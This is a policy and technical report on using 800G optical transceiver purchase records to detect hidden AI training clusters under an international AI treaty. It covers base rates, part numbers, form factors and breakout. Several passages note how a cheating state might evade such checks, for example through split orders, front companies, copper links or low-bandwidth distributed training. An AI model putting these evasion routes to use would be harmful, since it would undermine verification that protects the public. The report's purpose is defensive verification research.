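# Telling AI back-end networks apart from cloud, telecom and supercomputer demand for 800G optics

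## Which networks buy 800G optics, and why a verifier must tell them apart

An 800G optical transceiver is a plug-in module, small enough to hold in one hand, that turns electrical signals into light and back so two machines can exchange data over glass fiber at 800 gigabits per second in each direction. AI companies buy very large numbers of them to connect accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) they use to train and run their models. Cloud companies, telecom carriers and supercomputing centers buy them too.

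That overlap makes it harder to police an international agreement limiting the training of advanced AI. A government that secretly breaks the agreement still has to connect its accelerators, so the verifier (the body or state that checks compliance) may find its purchase of optics in a supplier's records or in customs data. A training cluster of about 1,250 accelerators would use 5,000 modules, but so might a cloud company upgrading an ordinary data center, and the modules in the two orders can be identical. The verifier has to determine what the order is for, usually without having seen the building.

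### Links, switches and layers

A fiber link needs a transceiver at each end. Traffic runs in both directions, so each transceiver converts outgoing electrical signals into light and incoming light back into electrical signals. A network with 1,000 optical links therefore contains 2,000 transceivers. Links of a few meters can use copper cable instead, which needs no optical transceivers.

Most links end at a switch, a box that reads the address on each packet of data and sends it out through the right port. A typical current model has 64 ports of 800G, far too few for thousands of accelerators, so operators arrange switches in layers. Servers plug into leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves. Data bound for a server on another leaf goes up to a spine and down again.

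Network designers choose how much capacity runs from each leaf up to the spine, and that capacity is expensive. *Use of BGP for Routing in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Lapukhov, Premji and Mitchell, 2016) gives the usual measure, oversubscription. A leaf with N ports facing servers and M ports of the same speed facing the spine has an oversubscription of N/M. At 1:1, every server can send at full speed to servers on other leaves at once.

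A Cisco reference design for clusters of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators, updated in August 2026, contains both kinds of network. In the network that joins the servers to storage and the outside world, each leaf switch has 72 ports of 400 gigabits facing down and 16 facing up, a ratio of 4.5:1. If all the servers on that leaf sent data upward at once, which ordinary servers seldom do, each would get about 22% of its port speed. Accelerators in a training run constantly send data at the same time, so the network between them has as much capacity going up as coming down.

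In the same document, the accelerator network for 1,152 accelerators uses 4,608 modules, or four per accelerator. The servers' network cards use 1,152, and the leaf ports they connect to use another 1,152. The 1,152 links between leaves and spines need the remaining 2,304.

### Five uses for the same module

An AI back-end network connects accelerators so they can work on one job. Here the term mainly means the links between racks, since the accelerators inside a GB300 rack have their own electrical links. Meta (2024) describes training clusters with two independent networks, a back-end for training and a front-end for tasks such as loading data, saving checkpoints and logging. In less than two years, Meta went from clusters of 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then to 129,000. In their talk *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*, Cisco engineers Nowell and Roberts (2026) say AI back-ends dominate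 the market for new port speeds.

The front-end network of a cloud data center connects servers to storage, users and the rest of the site. Its server ports are slower, moving from 25 to 200 gigabits per second, but the spine above them carries the traffic of many servers and is moving to 800G. Nowell and Roberts put the network bandwidth of a conventional rack at 3.2 to 12.8 terabits per second, while a GB300 rack in Cisco's design has 72 back-end ports of 800G, or 57.6 terabits per second. The cloud operator makes up the difference by having many more racks. An AI site also has a front-end network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a guide to its own clusters, describes separate compute, storage and management networks, so one AI project can place orders that seem to come from two different customers.

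Data-center interconnect (DCI) links separate buildings or sites, from a few kilometers apart on a campus to a hundred kilometers or more apart in different cities. The longer links need a different, more expensive kind of module. For most of its history, DCI carried user traffic and copies of data. Some operators now also build scale-across networks, in which accelerators in different buildings work on one job, so a DCI order can also be for AI.

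Telecom transport networks are the long-distance fiber networks that telephone and internet carriers use to move traffic from homes, phones and businesses between cities. The 800G modules in these networks plug into routers and work over regional distances, while the longest-reaching 400G types in Nowell and Roberts' catalogue reach more than 3,000 kilometers. Cisco alone has shipped more than 600,000 long-reach ports of the previous generation, 400G.

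Conventional supercomputers run scientific work such as weather forecasts and physics simulations. Each machine in the system typically holds one slice of the simulated space and exchanges values with the machines holding neighboring slices at every time step, so these systems also need a fast network with little oversubscription. Of the non-AI buyers, they are the hardest to tell apart from AI buyers because they can use the same hardware. Cisco, for example, offers its GB300 design to both cloud providers and supercomputing centers.

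### Why training needs so much bandwidth

The size of an AI back-end follows from the way developers train large models. In the conventional method, called synchronous training, many copies of a model each process a different batch of data and use it to calculate gradients, which are small corrections to the model's parameters. Before the next step begins, all the copies must combine their gradients and apply the same update so that they stay identical. Parshall (2026) says in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that developers want all the machines in a single building because of this constant exchange.

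Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, one full set comes to 1.342 × 10¹² bytes. A group of accelerators holding one copy of the model must send that much and receive that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average is

2 × 1.342 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second,

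which they round to 10¹¹. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, is another matter, because copies of the model have no need to talk to each other. Each takes in text and puts out text. A group of 72 GPUs producing 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second each, at two bytes per token, moves about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second. The gap is a factor of roughly 100,000.

One 800G port carries 10¹¹ bytes per second each way, so it would need over 13 seconds to send a full set of gradients, which is longer than the training step. With a port for each of 72 accelerators, the transfer takes under 0.2 seconds, and gradient traffic uses only a few percent of the ports' capacity on average over the whole step. Developers pay for the spare capacity because the traffic arrives in bursts, and accelerators that cost far more than the optics may stand idle until a burst is over.

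The estimate is arithmetic, and the experiment supporting it is small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers, each with two older A100 GPUs, joined by one 100-gigabit link. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters sustained about 2 gigabytes per second of traffic between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation, the heaviest inference job, peaked near 700 kilobytes per second. These results agree with the theory, but the test used only four GPUs and small models, far below the scale of a production cluster. It also covered only training that updates all of a model's weights. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts, consists largely of inference, and LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small fraction of the weights, gives the servers less data to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name both as possible exceptions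 but tested neither.

The factor of 100,000 applies between copies of a model. Inference can also need high bandwidth within a single copy spread over many machines. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a closely related model, discusses mixture-of-experts designs, which divide much of the model into specialist blocks and send each token to a few of them. When the blocks are on different machines, the network limits the model's speed. In the paper's idealized calculation, communication limits the model to one token every 14.76 milliseconds for each user. A company that only serves such models therefore has good reason to buy a fast back-end. A verifier who shows that an order is for an AI back-end has narrowed the possibilities a great deal, but still can't tell from that alone whether the buyer will train anything.

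A verifier could also make the opposite error and miss AI training that needs fewer 800G optics. In distributed training, separate groups of accelerators each train for many steps on their own and only occasionally combine results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one such method, DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, and total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives an earlier worked example in which the connection between groups must carry 13.1 megabytes per second, about a tenth of a gigabit per second, which an ordinary internet connection can handle. Large groups would still need 800G optics inside each group, so the method mostly makes orders smaller and more scattered rather than eliminating them.

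### Where purchase records fit in verification

Under a treaty of this kind, inspectors can watch the data centers that a country declares, but someone must also check that there are no undeclared ones. Researchers are least confident about this second task.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals to find the facility size below which each kind of check stops working. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022. They find that detection weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site of that size has cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on a small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. One satellite-image classifier they cite detected all the facilities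 above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

Those results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, a verifier cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, as the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public imagery. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity data can also help. Parshall calculates that a hidden site of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States big enough to mask such a load. But that search relies on detailed grid data from a cooperative country, which a cheating state may not supply.

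Purchase records are useful because a verifier can check them without seeing the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the network is a large part of a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design in which 8,192 GPUs need 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches, regardless of location.

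The 64-rack version of Cisco's design, whose back-end takes 18,432 modules of 800G, is about the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. Parshall rates a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators at about 18 H100-equivalents, or 2.25 each. If a GB300 accelerator counts for about the same, the Cisco design comes to roughly 10,400 H100-equivalents. Even a buyer who split up an order that large would find it hard to avoid leaving traces with suppliers and shippers. The 5,000-module order from the beginning would equip a site of about 2,800 H100-equivalents, well below what the satellite classifier could find.

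Far below that, the optics stop being useful evidence. One draft treaty sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, and Parshall considers a training run spread across hundreds of sites of that size. Each site would hold two servers, or a single newer one, and would have little or no use for an 800G switch.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification scheme with six main layers, including security features in the chips, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. It lists information from data-center suppliers among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider either too narrow to complete any verification task or open to clear workarounds. They still consider these mechanisms useful because the effort of evading a weak check can expose a violator to a stronger one. For example, a front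 company set up to disguise an optics order has employees, and one of them may reveal the scheme.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that governments look for hidden projects by searching customs records for a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. They cite a working precedent for follow-up checks in Blue Lantern, the program through which the US State Department checks, before and after shipment, who really receives exported arms. Their main example of a suspicious import is high-performance GPUs. The test gives fairly clear results for GPUs because nearly all the big buyers are AI data centers that could be on a register. For 800G optics, governments would also have to account for the needs of every cloud region, carrier backbone and supercomputer in the country, most of which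 have no reason to appear in an AI declaration. A surge in module imports may mean only that a cloud company has begun to replace its 400G spines.

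## What share of 800G equipment goes to AI back-end networks

How much an unexplained import of modules should worry a verifier depends partly on what share of the world's 800G equipment goes to AI back-ends. Statisticians call this the base rate, meaning the share of comparable orders that serve a given use, judged before the analyst knows anything about the specific order.

Ignoring the share of orders that are for AI back-ends leads to large mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders passing through customs are for back-ends, and some detail in the paperwork appears in 90% of back-end orders and 10% of the others. The detail then appears in 90 back-end orders and 90 of the 900 other orders, so an order that has it has a 50% chance of being for a back-end, though an analyst may feel 90% sure. If 750 of the 1,000 orders were for back-ends, the same detail would appear in 675 of them and only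 25 of the rest, and the chance would be 96%.

Nobody publishes the share of 800G orders that goes to AI back-end networks. Three market research firms publish fairly close substitutes, but each counts something different.

### Modules, dollars and switches

Manufacturers shipped over 42 million data-center modules of 400G and above in 2025, split between 400G and 800G, up more than 80% from the year before (Cignal AI, 2026). Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) puts shipments in the first three months of 2026 at almost 20 million, with 800G now the majority. An order of 5,000 modules is about one in 4,000 of that quarter's shipments, too small to identify in a market total. Cignal AI's analysts credit AI with the growth, but their published figures sort modules by speed and type and don't separate AI from other uses, so AI's share can't be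 calculated from them.

LightCounting estimates that AI clusters spent $16.5 billion on optics in 2025 and forecasts $26 billion for 2026, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. These figures cover Ethernet transceivers from 100G upward and co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip and so need no plug-in module. Comparing the 2025 figure with Cignal AI's total gives only weak support for the idea that AI makes up most of the market. Cignal AI reports $19 billion for all data-center optical components in 2025, which would put AI's share at 87%, but the two firms define the market differently and both totals mix 800G with slower parts.

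Dell'Oro Group found that sales of switches for AI back-ends passed sales for front-ends for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, within three years of the back-end market's emergence. That comparison is in dollars and covers every port speed. In back-ends, 800G made up the vast majority of Ethernet switch sales. In front-ends, ports of 100, 200 and 400 gigabits accounted for more than two thirds of sales in late 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group, which leaves at most about a third for 800G. If "vast majority" means about 90%, back-ends account for at least 2.7 times as much spending on 800G switches as front-ends. This estimate is rough because the two shares are from different quarters, and 800G's share of front-end sales has probably risen since late 2025.

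### Odds of about 3 to 1

Dell'Oro forecast that operators would install nearly 90 million 800G and 1.6T switch ports in front-end networks over five years, and more than three times as many in back-end networks (Carroll, 2025). If the multiple is three, back-end networks would account for about 270 million of 360 million ports, or 75%.

This roughly agrees with the 2.7 to 1 ratio from actual sales, but both figures come from the same firm, so they aren't independent. The forecast also changed considerably within a year. Dell'Oro Group's *51.2 and 102.4 Tbps Network Chips Will Enable 100M Shipments* (2024) predicted nearly 100 million front-end ports by 2028 and said back-ends had "the potential to double these deployments". Doubling would mean as many back-end ports as front-end ports, or a back-end share of 50%. The share implied by the firm's forecasts therefore rose from 50% in July 2024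 to 75% a year later.

The odds also shift when the analyst counts modules instead of switch ports. In Cisco's design for 1,152 accelerators, the back-end has 3,456 switch ports but 4,608 modules, or four modules for every three ports, because the network cards in the servers need modules too. The 800G ports in a front-end mostly connect switches to one another, so the number of modules there is closer to the number of ports. Odds of 3 to 1 in ports therefore become 4 to 1 in modules. If the builder uses copper for the short links between servers and leaf switches, the same back-end needs only 2,304 modules, and the odds drop to 2 to 1.

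InfiniBand, a networking standard that competes with Ethernet and is common in AI clusters, may instead raise the back-end share. Ethernet made up about two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in early 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). Most of the remaining third is presumably InfiniBand. Its sales more than tripled in the first quarter as NVIDIA shipped new 800G switches, as Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026* reports. Dell'Oro published the port forecast in a report on Ethernet switches, so its back-end figure may leave InfiniBand out. If it does, and if ports are split in the same proportion as sales, the odds with InfiniBand included would be 4.5 to 1.

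The ratio could be anywhere between roughly 2 to 1 and 4.5 to 1, so 3 to 1 is only a rough estimate.

A larger problem is that all of these odds describe ports or modules, while the analyst has to judge an order. Suppose a country's back-end builders buy 300,000 modules in 10 orders of 30,000, and its other buyers take 100,000 modules in 50 orders of 2,000. Three quarters of the modules are for back-ends, but only 10 of the 60 orders are. Cloud companies building AI sites buy in very large lots, so the back-end share of actual orders is probably well below 75%. None of the three firms publishes the number of orders. The best an analyst can do is compare an order with others of similar size, using a supplier's books if the treaty gives access to them.

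### What the two categories contain

Dell'Oro defines a back-end as the network that connects accelerated servers, meaning servers with GPUs or similar chips. A scientific supercomputer built from GPUs seems to fit that definition, so the 3 to 1 ratio does not separate AI systems from such supercomputers.

Front-end networks also serve AI. Dell'Oro counts the links that feed data to accelerated servers as front-end, and it expects AI to drive more than half of the growth in front-end switch sales over the next few years, as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* reports. Part of the reason is that AI agents need more ordinary processors to run tools and move data. The usual ratio was ten accelerators to one ordinary processor, but some sites are now approaching one to one. A verifier who only wants to know whether AI is involved should therefore start with an estimate above 75%, while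 one looking for training clusters should start below it, because back-end networks also serve inference.

*Scale-up* networks, which are part of the back-end category, connect the accelerators inside a rack or a small group so tightly that they work almost as one machine. Until mid-2026 these networks used hardly any Ethernet. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet scale-up has now entered volume production. Some of the growth in back-end sales therefore comes from equipment for links inside racks rather than from demand for 800G optics between them.

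### Telecom carriers and long links

Dell'Oro's forecast covers switch ports in data centers, so the 3-to-1 ratio leaves out telecom transport and most of the equipment for long links between sites. Those markets are smaller but not negligible.

Sales of optical transport equipment rose 10% to about $16 billion in 2025, while direct purchases by cloud providers rose around 50%, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Optical Transport Market Grew to $16 Billion in 2025*. Dell'Oro Group's *Optical transport equipment market up 15% year on year in 2Q 2026* puts cloud providers at 34% of revenue in that quarter, with carriers and other buyers making up the rest. The cloud share has probably risen since, because in the third quarter the whole market grew 24% year on year while vendors' revenue from North American cloud providers grew 75%, despite shortages that limited sales, according to the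 IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

Cloud companies and colocation companies, which rent out data center space, account for most of the spending on the expensive plug-in modules used for long links. These coherent modules encode data in the phase of light as well as its brightness. The two groups accounted for roughly $1.7 billion of the $2 billion spent on them in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *WDM Pluggable Optics Revenue to Reach $7.5 Billion by 2030* (2026). That is 85%, compared with 34% for transport equipment as a whole. Counting all coherent modules as telecom demand would therefore assign most of the spending to the wrong buyers. Cignal AI's own labels can lead to this mistake, because its "telecom" component revenue includes coherent modules that cloud companies buy. That revenue was $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $7.7 billion for data centers. It made up 21%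 of the combined revenue but a much smaller share of the modules, because each coherent module costs so much more.

Most of this cloud spending isn't for AI back-ends either, so far. In September 2026, Cignal AI (2026) attributed record optical spending to cloud companies, with almost no contribution yet from scale-across networks. It expects roughly $9 billion of scale-across spending by 2030. The exception is 800ZR+, a coherent 800G module for longer distances. Its shipments surged in early 2026 because Meta had begun the first large scale-across deployment, so the AI share of 800ZR+ shipments may already be high, although it remains tiny for coherent optics in general.

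### Adjusting for the country and the buyer

AI spending is very uneven across countries, so a world average mostly reflects the largest buyers. North America accounted for more than 40% of optical transport revenue in the second quarter of 2026. China's purchases fell steeply in the same quarter, which Dell'Oro attributes to a deliberate shift of spending from telecom to computing. They had already dropped 10% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2018, as 5G construction wound down, according to Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026). Telecom demand is therefore a weaker explanation for a jump in China's 800G imports than it would have been five years ago. In a country with several cloud regions and no large AI site, ordinary explanations such as cloud or telecom demand deserve more weight than the world figures suggest.

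The buyer's line of business also affects the odds that an 800G order is for an AI back-end network. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out accelerators, have much less use for a general-purpose front-end than older cloud companies do, and Dell'Oro Group expects them to be the fastest-growing group of back-end customers. An order from a telephone company should start with lower odds than one from a neocloud, but well above zero, because telephone companies can also run AI data centers. Deutsche Telekom opened one in Germany in February 2026, has sold all the capacity of its 10,000 GPUs, and is considering another 20,000.

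The treaty would change the base rate more than any of this. The 3 to 1 ratio comes from a market where companies build AI clusters openly. Under an agreement, inspectors would match most back-end orders to declared sites, and the verifier would worry about the rest. For example, a country might import 400,000 modules in a year at the world ratio, with 300,000 for back-ends and 100,000 for other uses. If 3,000 of the back-end modules go to a hidden cluster and inspectors account for the other 297,000, then 103,000 modules remain unexplained, and only about 3% of them are illicit. The starting odds that a module the verifier is examining is for a back-end would go from 3 to 1 in favor to about 33 to 1 against.

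Declarations from ordinary buyers would solve much of that problem. If cloud companies and carriers also documented 95,000 of their 100,000 modules, only 8,000 modules would remain unexplained, and 3,000 of those, or 38%, would belong to the hidden cluster. This is a good reason to ask ordinary buyers to keep records, even though the treaty doesn't restrict what they do.

### The move to 1.6T

All of these numbers will go out of date quickly, because AI builders move to each new port speed first and other buyers follow. *Foxconn subsidiary broadens AI interconnect role as 1.6T enters deployment* (Tu, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 800G was mainstream in AI clusters, 400G was still common in general cloud and business networks, and AI data centers were already moving to 1.6T.

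AI back-end networks are moving quickly from 800G to 1.6T. Suppliers were only sending out samples of 1.6T switches in the second quarter of 2026, but shipments passed one million ports in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Modules moved to 1.6T a little earlier than switches. Cignal AI expects shipments of more than 10 million 1.6T modules in 2026, and expects 800G module shipments to more than double from at least 20 million in 2025. At those volumes, 1.6T would make up about a fifth of module shipments at the two speeds. Dell'Oro expects most new back-end ports to be 1.6T by 2027 and 3.2T by 2030.

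Dell'Oro's port forecast combines 800G and 1.6T, so as back-ends move to 1.6T, the odds that 800G equipment is for an AI back-end fall below those for the combined total. For simplicity, this example assumes that all 90 million front-end ports are 800G. If a third of the 270 million back-end ports are 1.6T, the odds for 800G are 180 million to 90 million, or 2 to 1. If two thirds are 1.6T, the odds are even. For an order placed in late 2026, when back-ends still run mostly on 800G, odds of about 3 to 1 remain reasonable. By 2028 or so, even odds look like the better guess, and an order for 1.6T will be stronger evidence of an AI back-end than an order for 800G.

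Demand for a given network speed also continues after faster equipment arrives. Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas manufacturer, has agreed to supply a large cloud company with 800G modules from December 2026 to December 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AOI's Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*. By the contract's last years, many such modules may go into ordinary spine switches or replace failed parts in existing AI clusters. A government secretly building an AI cluster may well use older accelerators, and its 800G order would then be one of many innocent ones.

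## What a transceiver order shows: reach, fiber and form factor

An analyst can start with an estimate from market figures, then raise or lower it based on details of the order. The module's part number is one of the most useful details. It encodes how far the module can send light and often what kind of equipment it fits.

### Reading a part number

Cisco sells a module called OSFP-800G-DR8. OSFP is the form factor (the standard shape, connector and cooling design), and 800G is the speed. DR means a reach of 500 meters. The 8 is the number of optical channels, each carrying 100 gigabits per second over its own pair of fibers.

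Arista, a maker of data-center switches, builds its part numbers in much the same way. In OSFP-800G-2FR4, FR stands for a reach of 2 kilometers, and the 2 in front means the module contains two 400G interfaces with four channels each. An FR4 interface sends its four channels as four colors of light through one pair of fibers, so the whole module needs two pairs where a DR8 needs eight. A thousand links of one kilometer would take 2,000 kilometers of fiber pairs with 2FR4 modules and 8,000 with DR8 modules.

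The table lists the main 800G types, with reaches from Arista, from Nowell and Roberts and, for the two longest types, from Cisco (2025).

| Type | Longest link | Fiber | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR8, VR8 | 50 to 100 m | Multimode, 8 pairs | Server to leaf, or leaf to spine in a small hall |
| DR8 (also 2xDR4) | 500 m | Single-mode, 8 pairs | Leaf to spine, and increasingly server to leaf |
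| DR8-2 | 2 km | Single-mode, 8 pairs | Across a very large building or to the one next door |
| 2xFR4 | 2 km | Single-mode, 2 pairs | The same, where fiber is scarce |
| 2xLR4 | 10 km | Single-mode, 2 pairs | Between buildings on a campus |
| 800ZR | 120 km with amplifiers | Single-mode, 1 pair | Between data centers in one region |
| 800G ZR+ | Over 1,000 km with amplifiers | Single-mode, 1 pair | Regional networks of carriers and cloud companies, scale-across networks |

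Manufacturers use different names for the same type of module. Arista uses XDR8 or 2XDR4 for the type Cisco calls DR8-2. Cisco sells a QSFP-DD version as QDD-8X100G-FR, which a reader could mistake for the two-pair FR4. NVIDIA's codes have to be looked up. MMS4X00-NM and MMS4X00-NS are both single-mode modules, but the first reaches 500 meters and the second only 100. MMA4Z00-NS is multimode and reaches 50 meters.

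The speed in a supplier's records may be that of each port rather than the whole module. NVIDIA's *400Gbps (100G-PAM4) Transceivers and Fiber Parts List* includes 800G modules because each contains two 400G ports. For the same reason, NVIDIA's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List* includes 1.6T modules. An analyst who searches only for "800G" could therefore miss 800G modules listed under 400G and count 1.6T modules listed under 800G.

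If the paperwork is vague, an inspector can learn a lot by looking at the modules themselves. SR8 and DR8 modules have wide sockets for cables with many fibers, while FR4, LR4 and coherent modules have small sockets for a single pair of fibers. Cisco also color-codes its pull tabs, and the tab on its DR8 is orange.

### Why longer links cost more

Multimode fiber has a wide core, so a manufacturer can aim a cheap laser into it without much precision. The light takes many paths down the fiber, some longer than others, so each pulse spreads out. At 100 gigabits per channel, neighboring pulses blur together after 50 to 100 meters. Single-mode fiber has a core so narrow that the light has only one path, and the pulses stay sharp for kilometers. But the lasers cost more, and the manufacturer has to align them with the core much more precisely.

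Over longer distances, the fiber also absorbs more of the light, and the slightly different wavelengths within each pulse drift apart, so the receiver makes more errors. Nowell and Roberts describe how the coming generation of modules, with 200 gigabits per channel, will correct these errors. Up to 500 meters, the error correction built into the switch is enough. From 2 to 10 kilometers, the module adds a second code. Beyond 10 kilometers, the module corrects errors on the fiber separately from those inside the equipment. Modules for the longest links are coherent, so they also need a precise reference laser and heavy signal processing.

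Inside a data center, a transceiver's power draw hardly rises with reach. Cisco (2025) rates both its 50-meter and 500-meter OSFP modules at 16 watts, and its QSFP-DD modules at 15 watts for 50 meters and 17 for 2 kilometers. Coherent modules draw much more, up to 28 watts for 800ZR and 30 for ZR+, according to Nowell and Roberts.

The price already rises between 50 and 100 meters. Arrow's *NVIDIA Fiber Optic Transceivers*, a distributor's price list, lists the 50-meter multimode module at $2,189 to $2,735 and the 100-meter single-mode module at $3,738 to $4,670, or 71% more. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, but when a customs record contains only a quantity and a total value, the price per module may still be enough to separate coherent modules from short-reach ones.

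A back-end network in one building has little use for a 10-kilometer module, so an order of mostly LR4 or coherent modules probably serves links between buildings. An order for short-reach modules is less informative, because every kind of buyer has short links. Cisco (2025) markets its DR8 module for the front-end and back-end of AI systems, high-performance computing, business networks and service providers. A telephone company, for example, needs DR8 modules to connect equipment within its buildings. An analyst who sees an order for only DR8 modules can rule out long-distance links but not much more.

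### Fins, flat tops and sockets

An 800G module produces about 16 watts of heat in a metal case roughly 12 centimeters long. Manufacturers remove that heat in different ways, and each kind of socket accepts only some modules.

A standard OSFP module has cooling fins on top, and air-cooled switches blow air through them. A flat-top OSFP, also called OSFP-RHS, has no fins and relies on a heat sink attached to the socket. NVIDIA's *LinkX User Guide for 400Gbps 100G-PAM4 OSFP & QSFP112-based Cables and Transceivers* explains that the finned module is too tall for the openings on server network cards, so cards with OSFP sockets take flat-tops. Other cards take QSFP112, a smaller 400G module with four electrical lanes instead of eight. In NVIDIA's range for this generation, QSFP112 modules and single-port 400G OSFP modules fit only server cards.

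A finned module therefore almost certainly goes into a switch, while a flat-top usually goes into a server. But more flat-tops are going into switches, because NVIDIA's newer liquid-cooled models take them. An analyst who sees flat-tops should check which switches the same buyer ordered.

QSFP-DD, the other common form factor for 800G switches, has the same basic shape as QSFP112 but adds a second row of contacts. Arista offers five of its nine 800G transceivers in both OSFP and QSFP-DD. OSFP modules have about 50% more surface area and run 5 to 15°C cooler. QSFP-DD ports accept older 40G and 100G modules without an adapter, which gives a cloud company or carrier with a lot of 100G equipment a reason to prefer QSFP-DD. NVIDIA doesn't use QSFP-DD for InfiniBand.

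QSFP-DD is therefore only slight evidence against a back-end network. An OSFP module at one end of a link works with a QSFP-DD module at the other if both use the same optical standard, so a builder can connect flat-top OSFP modules in AI servers to QSFP-DD switches. Juniper, another switch maker, also supports both types at 800G. The choice between them mostly reflects whose switches the buyer prefers, and a government hiding a cluster could easily pick the less suspicious type.

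### The server end of the link

Links between switches use the same modules whatever the network is for, but links to servers differ widely. Ordinary cloud servers are only now moving from 25G ports toward 200G, while each accelerator in a new AI server typically has 400G or 800G of dedicated bandwidth.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives figures for one such server in *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). Its eight GPUs share 6.4 terabits per second of back-end bandwidth, or 800 gigabits each. That total is about 21 times the 300 gigabits per second of the front-end connection, which carries all the server's other traffic. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a parts list for clusters of its GB300 accelerators, lists 72 server-side 800G modules per rack, one for each accelerator.

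An order with a thousand flat-top 800G modules for network cards is therefore hard to explain as a front-end upgrade. The market data fit this pattern. Crehan Research's *Server-Class Ethernet NIC Revenues Have Doubled in Just Two Years* (2026) reports that sales of 200G and 400G network cards more than tripled in a year and rose to over half of the market's revenue, mainly because of AI. But it also reports strong growth in cards for general cloud servers, business networks and storage, and high-speed cards are also common in the front-end connections of AI servers.

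Some servers without accelerators already have very fast connections. AWS rents out such servers with up to 600 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, for jobs such as virtual firewalls, load balancing and data analysis. Microsoft has doubled the maximum for its cloud servers to 400 gigabits per second, for both general-purpose and AI machines. Both figures are totals for a server, which may have several ports. Microsoft connects each server to two switches, so two 200G links would be enough. These machines weaken the test more at 400G than at 800G. A cloud company also needs far fewer firewalls than ordinary servers.

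Storage is a more common exception. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a separate 400G InfiniBand network for storage, with its own flat-top modules, and lists 800G server-side modules for the optional Ethernet version. In the GB300 parts list, each rack also takes 36 QSFP112 modules of 400G for storage and management traffic, and the cluster's support servers take another 48. An analyst who counted every server-side module as a back-end link would overestimate the number of accelerators. In both designs the storage serves an AI cluster, so the mistake affects the size estimate more than the conclusion that AI is involved. But a company building fast storage for ordinary customers could buy similar modules.

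The test can't distinguish AI clusters from conventional supercomputers, which can use the same hardware, and it can also miss AI clusters. If the builder connects servers to leaf switches with copper cables, the order may contain no server-side modules, so their absence is only weak evidence that the order isn't for an AI cluster.

### One module, several links

Most 800G modules can serve more than one link, an arrangement called breakout. NVIDIA's switch modules contain two 400G ports with separate fiber sockets, so one module can connect to two servers. In the GB300 parts list, eighteen 800G switch-side modules connect to the 36 storage and management modules in each rack. Arista's and Cisco's 800G modules can also split into eight 100G links.

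Breakout distorts any attempt to work out the size of a cluster from a module count. At four back-end modules per accelerator, the ratio in NVIDIA's GB300 parts list, 5,000 modules serve 1,250 accelerators. Suppose the buyer instead has older H100s, each with a single-port 400G card. Two accelerators then share one 800G module on the leaf switch, and their traffic needs two more between the leaf and the spine. That is three modules for every two accelerators:

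5,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3,333 accelerators.

NVIDIA's own H100 servers also use twin-port 800G modules at the server end, which raises the count to two modules per accelerator, so the order would serve 2,500 accelerators. The same order could therefore serve between 1,250 and 3,333 accelerators. The range is narrower in computing power, because 1,250 GB300s equal about 2,800 H100s. The easiest way to tell the cases apart is to look for matching 400G modules, since the buyer with single-port cards would need 3,333 of them.

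Analysts can undercount ports if they assume that each transceiver serves only one. LightCounting estimates that NVIDIA's EOS system uses about 22,000 800G transceivers, each serving two 400G ports. Counting one port per transceiver would give about 22,000 ports instead of about 44,000.

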